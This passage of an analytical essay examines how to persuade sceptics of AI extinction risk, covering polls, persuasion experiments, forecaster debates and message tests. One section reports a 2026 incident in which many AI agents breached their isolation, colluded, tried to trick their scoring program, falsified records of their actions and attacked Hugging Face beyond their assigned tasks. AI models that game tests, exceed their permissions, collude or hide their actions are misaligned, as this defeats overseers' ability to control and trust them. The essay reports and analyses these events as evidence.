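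### Whether people with low estimates agree

A 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities seems to show that people don't need a high estimate of the risk to want action. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was around 1%, but an estimated 59% of US adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. When the researchers asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

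Rethink Priorities did not report how agreement varied with people's estimates, so its totals don't show whether people who thought extinction very unlikely still wanted governments to act. In a group of 100 adults who match the poll, 59 agree with the statement and about 50 put the chance of extinction at 15% or more. Even if all 50 agree, the other nine who agree must have estimates below 15%. But those nine could all have answered 10%, and the 41 who did not agree could include everyone who answered zero or 1%, as long as no more than 41 people did.

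The same totals would also be consistent with 59% of people agreeing at every estimate of the risk, from 0% to 100%. Under the expected-loss argument, we would expect a pattern in between, with much less agreement among people who put the risk at 0% than among those who put it at 1%. Rethink Priorities asked the same people both questions, so anyone with the individual answers could check by calculating the share who agree at each estimate (0%, 1%, 5% and so on).

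Agreement with the statement and fear of AI may not always go together. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, although most of them still agreed. Yet in YouGov's poll two months earlier, adults under 30 were the most concerned about AI ending humanity. This is weak evidence, because the two polls used different samples and neither comparison involves people's estimates of the risk.

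The statement is also easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any law, price or delay. Some people may have agreed because experts had signed it or because making something a priority sounds sensible. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not carry over to specific policies, and that people may also support a particular measure without thinking AI belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The aide who puts the risk at one in a thousand could easily be one of those people.

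## Giving reasons that may change the estimate

A senator's aide who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand may support a cheap safety law but reject a costly pause in AI development. To win the aide's support for the pause, a speaker has to give reasons to think the estimate is too low. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, from a paragraph of text to two months of paid debate. People new to the subject often raised their estimates a little, but people who had already thought hard about it mostly didn't change theirs.

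### Why people say they aren't worried

After its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked another 1,101 US adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and why. The researchers sorted the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed. One answer could contain several.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
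| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no body | under 1% |

People can give the most common reason for disagreeing with the statement however likely they think extinction is, so raising their estimate may not win their support. The statement's wording also encourages this objection, because it ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43% compared with 28%).

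Many people who said "not yet" seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. They may have assumed that the danger will grow slowly enough for governments to react. A speaker can ask the aide how much warning they expect and what it would look like. Some people who trusted in human control claimed that an AI can only do what somebody has programmed it to do. A speaker can test that claim directly against evidence of how AI systems behave.

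Rethink Priorities warned that these reasons may be rationalisations. People often don't know why they believe something and come up with an explanation when asked. They may also have several reasons for the same view, so answering the one they mention may not change their mind. Films may influence more people than the 3% who mentioned science fiction. The researchers didn't formally analyse the answers of people who agreed with the statement. Many of those people just repeated that AI was risky, so it's hard to tell what had convinced them.

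### How much a reason should change an estimate

The same piece of evidence should move a 50% estimate by many percentage points and a 0.1% estimate by almost none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI will cause extinction, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI won't.

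| Estimate before | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |

The aide therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to move from 0.1% to 1%. Evidence that would move an undecided listener from 50% to 67% would move the aide only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A speaker who measures success in percentage points will think the aide stubborn, even when both listeners have responded to the evidence in the same way.

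### Short written arguments

Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds to find out which of ten arguments they had written up for AI being an existential risk persuaded the public. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again. Some read a control text instead. It had the same introduction, which described what followed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

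In the first round, every argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Grace and Young left the counterarguments out of the main round of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Starting estimates were already high, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%.

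Even that small rise may be partly chance. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and a gap that large would appear about one time in fifteen if people were changing their answers at random. Some of the changes probably were random. Participants who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, most likely because it is hard to hit the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

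The ratings were no more reliable than the estimates. The text about music was rated third most compelling but came third from last at raising estimates. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophically powerful tools, raised estimates most, followed by arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent. The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it mentioned a figure lower than many readers' own estimates. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so another poll could easily produce a different order.

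The effect of the counterarguments matters more to a speaker than the ranking. Grace and Young's evidence for that effect is weak, because they had only 40 participants and did not randomly assign them to read the counterarguments. But the aide will hear counterarguments from colleagues anyway, and if the speaker leaves them out, any increase in the aide's estimate may last only until then.

### Articles, videos and headlines

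News items seemed to produce larger changes. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) reports ten surveys of 50 people each, run for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of existential risks. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. The material included Vox's 500-word summary of the case and videos of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

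Georgiadis had no control group, so some of this rise may come from people giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted, which is easy to guess after reading an article about the danger of AI. Georgiadis didn't check how long the effect lasted, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If the same share of this rise persisted, the average would settle at about 17%.

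The Observatory also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted someone's awareness as increased if AI appeared on their list or moved up it after the article or video. This happened for 40% of participants on average. But an article about AI brings AI to mind, and this measure cannot record a fall in awareness. If Grace and Young had counted only increases, they would have reported the 20% of their participants who became more worried and left out the 15% who became less worried.

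Videos raised estimates more than articles did. That may be because they were videos, or because people had heard of Musk and Hawking.

Noah Wilson ran a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds is a weak test, because they may say yes to be polite.

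The largest and best designed of these studies is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It consisted of three experiments with 10,800 people, who came from the US and the UK according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, headlines about existential risk increased concern about catastrophic risks. Different people saw different headlines, so the increase can't be merely an effect of answering the same questions twice. But this finding is about concern, not estimates of the probability.

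### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

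Each of the 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was, because a median of grouped answers can only jump from one range to the next. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

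How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject.

| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The top row doesn't show how sceptics respond, because these newcomers were not sceptics. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's familiarity with the subject and their estimates before the event, so the newcomers probably started near 50%, like the rest of the audience. They had also chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title says that everyone will die. The survey shows how a sympathetic audience responds to such an event, which isn't much help in predicting how the aide would respond.

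Other factors could explain part of the rise. The study had no control group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Half the audience is missing from the matched sample, and people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Soares was both the main speaker and an author of the study. The survey was anonymous, but as the paper acknowledges, people may still have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

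The participants also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too, and took this as evidence that these people had really changed their beliefs, but social pressure could produce the same pattern. Even if the newcomers really were more certain after an hour, that is not clearly an improvement, because experts disagree so widely on the question.

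### Eight weeks of debate

Sceptics might change their estimates if they had much longer to consider the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

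The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on the risk before the debate started. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from organisations such as DeepMind.

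Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent rule by AI over a large and prosperous population would not have counted.

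Even these small changes owed little to the debate. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, but four lowered theirs, and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had reacted more strongly than these participants had expected to the release of GPT-4, a much more capable language model than its predecessors.

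At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have put them, so the sceptics hadn't simply failed to understand the arguments. This counts against the idea, suggested by Field's survey, that experts are sceptical mainly because they don't know the safety literature. Learning about it hardly changed the minds of these 11 sceptics, though it may change the minds of some people who have never heard the arguments.

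Bayes' rule gives a rough way to compare all these results.

| Test | Estimate before | Estimate after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and Young, main round (mean) | 24% | about 25% | 1.1 |
| Georgiadis (mean) | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| Kestin and Soares (mean) | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, worried group (median) | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

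The Harvard audience's mean rose by six percentage points and the sceptics' median by 0.02, but in odds the sceptics' change was nearly as large. None of these tests produced anything close to the tenfold increase in odds that would take the aide from 0.1% to 1%. Some individuals may have moved much further than their group's average, but a speaker shouldn't expect a tenfold change from an ordinary talk.

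Other long debates between experts have also had mixed results. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg's group was small and unusual. Its sceptics had good records as forecasters and had already defended low estimates in a tournament. An aide who has never thought about the subject may be easier to persuade. Even so, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed version of Rosenberg's study published in 2025, explores the limits of such exchanges.

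### What the sceptics said would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't. The researchers calculated that learning whether it happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

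The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as AI systems seeking power in harmful ways or the development of new lethal technologies. The worried group cared more about whether researchers were learning to give AI systems the right goals. Faster progress in AI's abilities would have changed few minds, since the median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. A speaker is therefore unlikely to change such a listener's estimate by showing how capable AI has become.

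They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100. The worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

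A consistent sceptic can't expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming discovery by 2030. They might go up to 3.4% if it happens and down to 0.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 1%. For the same reason, an aide whose estimate is 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. If they thought this was more likely, their estimate should already be higher.

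A speaker can still ask the aide, "What would you have to see by 2030 to say 1%?" The answer shows which reasons are worth discussing. Asking this also commits the speaker to naming something that would lower their own estimate.

For each group, one of the most informative events was a change of mind among their own peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, though some may want to agree with their group.

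### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave speakers the kind of real case the sceptics had asked for. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, partly to coordinate the attack.

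Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and this search led to the attack. They researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

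The attack counts against the belief that an AI only does what it is told. It also fits the theory of instrumental convergence, since the agents had the modest goal of getting a passing score, and they sought access and hid their tracks because both would help them reach it. Sceptics who said the theory had no real examples now have one, although on a small scale.

The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity died down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, so the attack is little evidence about whether people could stop AI systems that were trying to kill them.

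How far the aide's estimate should move depends on the reasons behind it. Suppose the aide thinks there is a 1% chance that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes, and a 10% chance that this ends in extinction if they do, which gives an overall estimate of one in a thousand. After the attack, the 1% is hard to defend, and replacing it with 100% would raise the estimate to 10%. But the aide could reasonably lower the 10% figure, having now seen AI systems disobey without killing anyone. A colleague with the same original estimate may have expected disobedience all along and thought extinction very unlikely to follow. The attack gives such a colleague little reason to change the estimate.

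The response to an incident is evidence too. Three of the worried forecasters lowered their estimates in 2023 because society had reacted well to GPT-4. Someone might become a little more hopeful after learning that OpenAI let outside investigators examine the attack, or less hopeful after learning how much the agents did before anyone stopped them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her as saying the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and said the opinion was her own. She was describing how far the agents got towards a takeover. Listeners could easily mistake the figure for a 50% chance of takeover or extinction, so a speaker who quotes it needs to explain the difference.

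A speaker should also use the latest account of what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before METR's report, says the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that the agents broke in mainly to understand the scoring. A sceptic who notices an outdated detail has a reason to distrust the rest. The Decoder also reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which makes it harder to dismiss this one as a single company's mistake.

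METR's findings have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### Trying the story on doubtful listeners

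Focus groups provide the closest thing to a test of this evidence on sceptics. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups with conservative and liberal men and women, one in late July and one in August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

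The result fits the sceptical forecasters' stated preference for real cases over theory, but it is weak evidence that the story itself made the difference, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The August version included an open admission that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have disarmed some listeners. It also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious had no control group and gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It also reports that a risk became plausible, which could mean someone went from zero to one in a million or from 1% to 20%.

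National polls showed no comparable jump after the attack, but voters may have missed the news or heard only a headline, whereas the focus groups heard a full account. The July groups supported all six safety measures Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A speaker who only wants support for such measures may therefore not need the story.

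## Choosing between extinction and nearer harms as the subject

If people will support safety measures without worrying about catastrophe, a speaker may see no reason to mention extinction. A senator's aide probably knows someone who fears losing their job to AI, and may have read about teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. Both subjects are easier to raise in a meeting than extinction. Campaigners disagree about whether to focus on these nearer harms instead, and some critics think nobody should talk to officials about extinction at all.

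### What each side recommends

The campaign group ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour naming extinction plainly. One reason is that few people think of AI as a possible cause of extinction until somebody mentions it, as the 2024 British survey suggested. Another is that both groups want to stop companies from building superintelligence, and job losses alone hardly justify that. Some advocates also advise speakers to present the concern as obvious and sensible, because embarrassment can look like doubt. Even people who share the concern have objected that a speaker shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. That objection is right when the listener is an aide who puts the risk at one in a thousand, but the speaker can be calm and direct without pretending that the aide already agrees.

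Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend starting with harms that people already notice. They come from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the campaign agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They take extinction seriously, but argue that few voters care about AI, and that lobbyists and officials decide such issues among themselves. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% worried about what AI would do to jobs and 60% about what it would do to relationships. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* makes a similar case for Britain, where 74% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. People there also encounter AI in hiring tools and credit scores, though they may not call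 it AI.

The critics want less talk of extinction for a different reason. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and child abuse material, although the Lords did not rule out catastrophe. Other critics suspect the companies' motives. A writer in Undark pointed out that warning of a hypothetical threat costs AI firms much less than dealing with the harm they already cause. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* treats the warnings as a sales pitch to investors.

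### The Seismic message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 people in the US to compare 18 short messages about AI. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction) and kept all 18 similar in length.

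The researchers used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each person saw every message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. They recruited people from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

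Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so their wording seemed to matter least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

The groups differed somewhat in what they preferred:

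- People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to jobs and children.
- Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and people without children ranked that theme second.
- People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did.
- Weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
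- Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the result for the youngest adults contradicts this. They showed little enthusiasm, but a speaker at a university shouldn't assume that the national ranking of themes applies there.

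Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of a single message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Three clumsily worded messages could likewise have made extinction do badly, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

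### What a MaxDiff ranking can show

A simple way to score a message in such a test is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

In each question, people pick one message as best and one as worst, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores average zero however good or bad they are. A negative score means only that people picked the message as worst more often than as best.

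Suppose four messages would persuade 30, 29, 28 and 27 people out of 100 to sign a petition. If people can sense these differences, the fourth message will lose nearly every comparison, although it is almost as persuasive as the first. It would also come last if it persuaded nobody. MaxDiff can't distinguish these cases, so the Seismic test shows only that people found extinction messages less compelling than the alternatives, not that extinction messages fail to persuade.

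Other evidence suggests that messages about extinction don't fail completely. Articles and videos about extinction raised the average estimate of the risk in Georgiadis's surveys, though there was no control group. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% of 1,001 US voters in a YouGov poll of July 2023 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which is entirely about extinction. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed a year later. Agreeing with a statement is easier than contacting a representative, but so is calling a message compelling.

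An average can also hide the people who matter most to a campaign. If a message is the favourite of 10% of people and the least favourite of 40%, it will score badly. But most people never contact their representative about anything, and those 10% might include many of the few who would.

The ranking also depends on which concerns are listed. In the same month, Clearer Thinking had 403 people rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control received the highest ratings, and the other 13 had similar ratings to one another. None of the top three was a theme in the Seismic test. Clearer Thinking didn't include children's access to inappropriate content, although children were Seismic's second-best theme.

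### Why extinction may have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about death and become defensive when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. They also engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. All three ideas have support in other fields, but the message test examined none of them, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these ideas apply to AI.

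The results fit the first explanation badly. In the focus groups, people who talked about children and AI repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide. Despite this painful reminder of death, the theme of children and AI ranked second, and weapons of mass destruction, another deadly subject, ranked third.

Personal experience explains more, but not everything. Far more people have experienced inequality than weapons of mass destruction, yet inequality scored lower. The authors suggest that the wars then in the news had raised the scores for weapons. Many people credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion. The authors think it succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If they are right, extinction messages should work better once people know of a real case of AI out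 of control. Engagious found roughly this when it told people the Hugging Face story.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and expects AI to eliminate millions of jobs has good reason to find a message about jobs more compelling, even if they understand exponential growth and aren't afraid of death. The test didn't measure how likely people thought extinction was, so it can't rule this out.

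The paper also says there was no strong evidence that concern about extinction had grown after three years of warnings, and cites Google searches as one sign of this. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and hardly changed during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. The paper accepts that searches are a poor measure of concern, and searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that August. People who looked up one danger may have then looked up another. The claim about stagnant concern also predates the Hugging Face attack and the polls of September 2026, so a repeat of the test might produce a different order.

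### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The critics would have a strong case for keeping extinction out of public debate if headlines about it made people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested for this effect in experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with opening text, all on the same theme, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines shown to different groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

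The table compares people who saw the existential-risk headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the last column shows which ones remain significant after the researchers' correction for this.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
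| AI's capability to cause existential risks | first, 1–5 | +0.28 | yes |
| | third, 1–5 | +0.25 | yes |
| | third, 1–10 | +0.31 | no |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | first, 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| | third, 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| | third, 1–10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | second, 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
| | third, 1–10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact of immediate harms | second, 1–10 | −0.42 | narrowly no |
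| | third, 1–10 | +0.11 | no |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, and the one fall disappeared in the larger third experiment. The only figure still statistically significant after correction is a rise, so reading about extinction may have made some people slightly more alert to immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the study, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong for results this mixed. Hoes herself made a weaker claim to the University of Zurich, that talk of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

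The experiments provide less evidence about how to change someone's estimate of the risk. The paper describes the effect as more concern about catastrophic risks, but the clearest results come from a question about how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can believe AI is capable of causing a problem and still think it never will. Hoes and Gilardi later asked about likelihood and impact separately because they noticed that the question mixed several ideas.

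In those later answers, respondents rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact. The similar impact ratings should worry anyone who relies on the expected-loss argument. The scale may partly explain them, since it ends at 10 and leaves no room for a loss millions of times larger. It is still possible that many listeners who accept that AI could kill everyone don't, without prompting, treat that as much worse than misinformation or job losses.

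### Whether it distracts governments

The critics' complaint is mainly about governments, so an experiment on individuals can't settle it. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings has to choose what to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

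Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, partly because it brings hype and investment to AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that they would have to show that the hype exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it drew effort away from present harms. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. The paper finds similar gaps elsewhere in the argument. The critics' conclusion could still be true, though, because discussing extinction could leave a committee less time for present harms.

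*From Paperclips to Bombs* analysed posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI and have long discussed extinction. It found that discussion shifted towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most people who posted wrote about the full range of risks, so the forum hadn't split into rival camps. This is slight evidence that caring about extinction doesn't stop people from caring about nearer harms, although forum members don't have to divide a budget between the two.

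### What an article about nearer harms does

The Seismic test compared messages but didn't measure whether reading one changed people's views. An experiment from May 2024 measured this in a sample of more than 3,000 Americans that matched the population on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers randomly assigned some people to read nothing else and others to read one of two mock news articles of about 400 words. One article described how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same topics but stressed the risks, such as serious errors, more surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write.

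Compared with people who read only the definition, those who read about the risks rated AI's effect on daily life 0.80 points worse on a seven-point scale. The positive article improved the rating by only half as much. The article about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one had no effect on it. (The paper reports identical figures for two other questions, on whether the benefits outweigh the risks and on support for developing AI, so one set may be a copying error.)

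The experiment has a flaw that could exaggerate these effects. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on their article. This removed the least attentive people from the groups that read articles, but not from the control group, which had no article. The articles also listed several harms together, so nobody can tell which harm changed people's minds.

An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to testing extinction. Some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't read it. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The two experiments do not show that nearer harms are more persuasive than extinction, because this message was one sentence and the other was a whole article.

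### Whether support carries over

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who get involved because they worry about jobs or children will support laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. Public anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that it might instead lead only to age limits and content warnings. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, leaves out that caveat and says that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change".

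How much carries over depends on the law.

| Measure | What it does about jobs or children | What it does about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and unemployment pay | helps people who lose work | nothing |
| Age limits on chatbots | protects some children | nothing |
| Safety tests before release | can catch chatbots that encourage self-harm | helps only if the tests also look for signs of loss of control |
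| Duty to report incidents | reveals harm to users | gives early warning of systems that escape their limits |
| A halt to building superintelligence | may slow job losses, but leaves today's chatbots as they are | blocks the main route to extinction, if everyone complies |

The best evidence that support carries over comes from the 2024 article experiment. People who read about schools, surveillance and errors agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications. A general preference for caution would help the case for testing AI against any danger. But the same article lowered trust in science by 0.22 points, which is awkward for a speaker who will later cite scientists' estimates.

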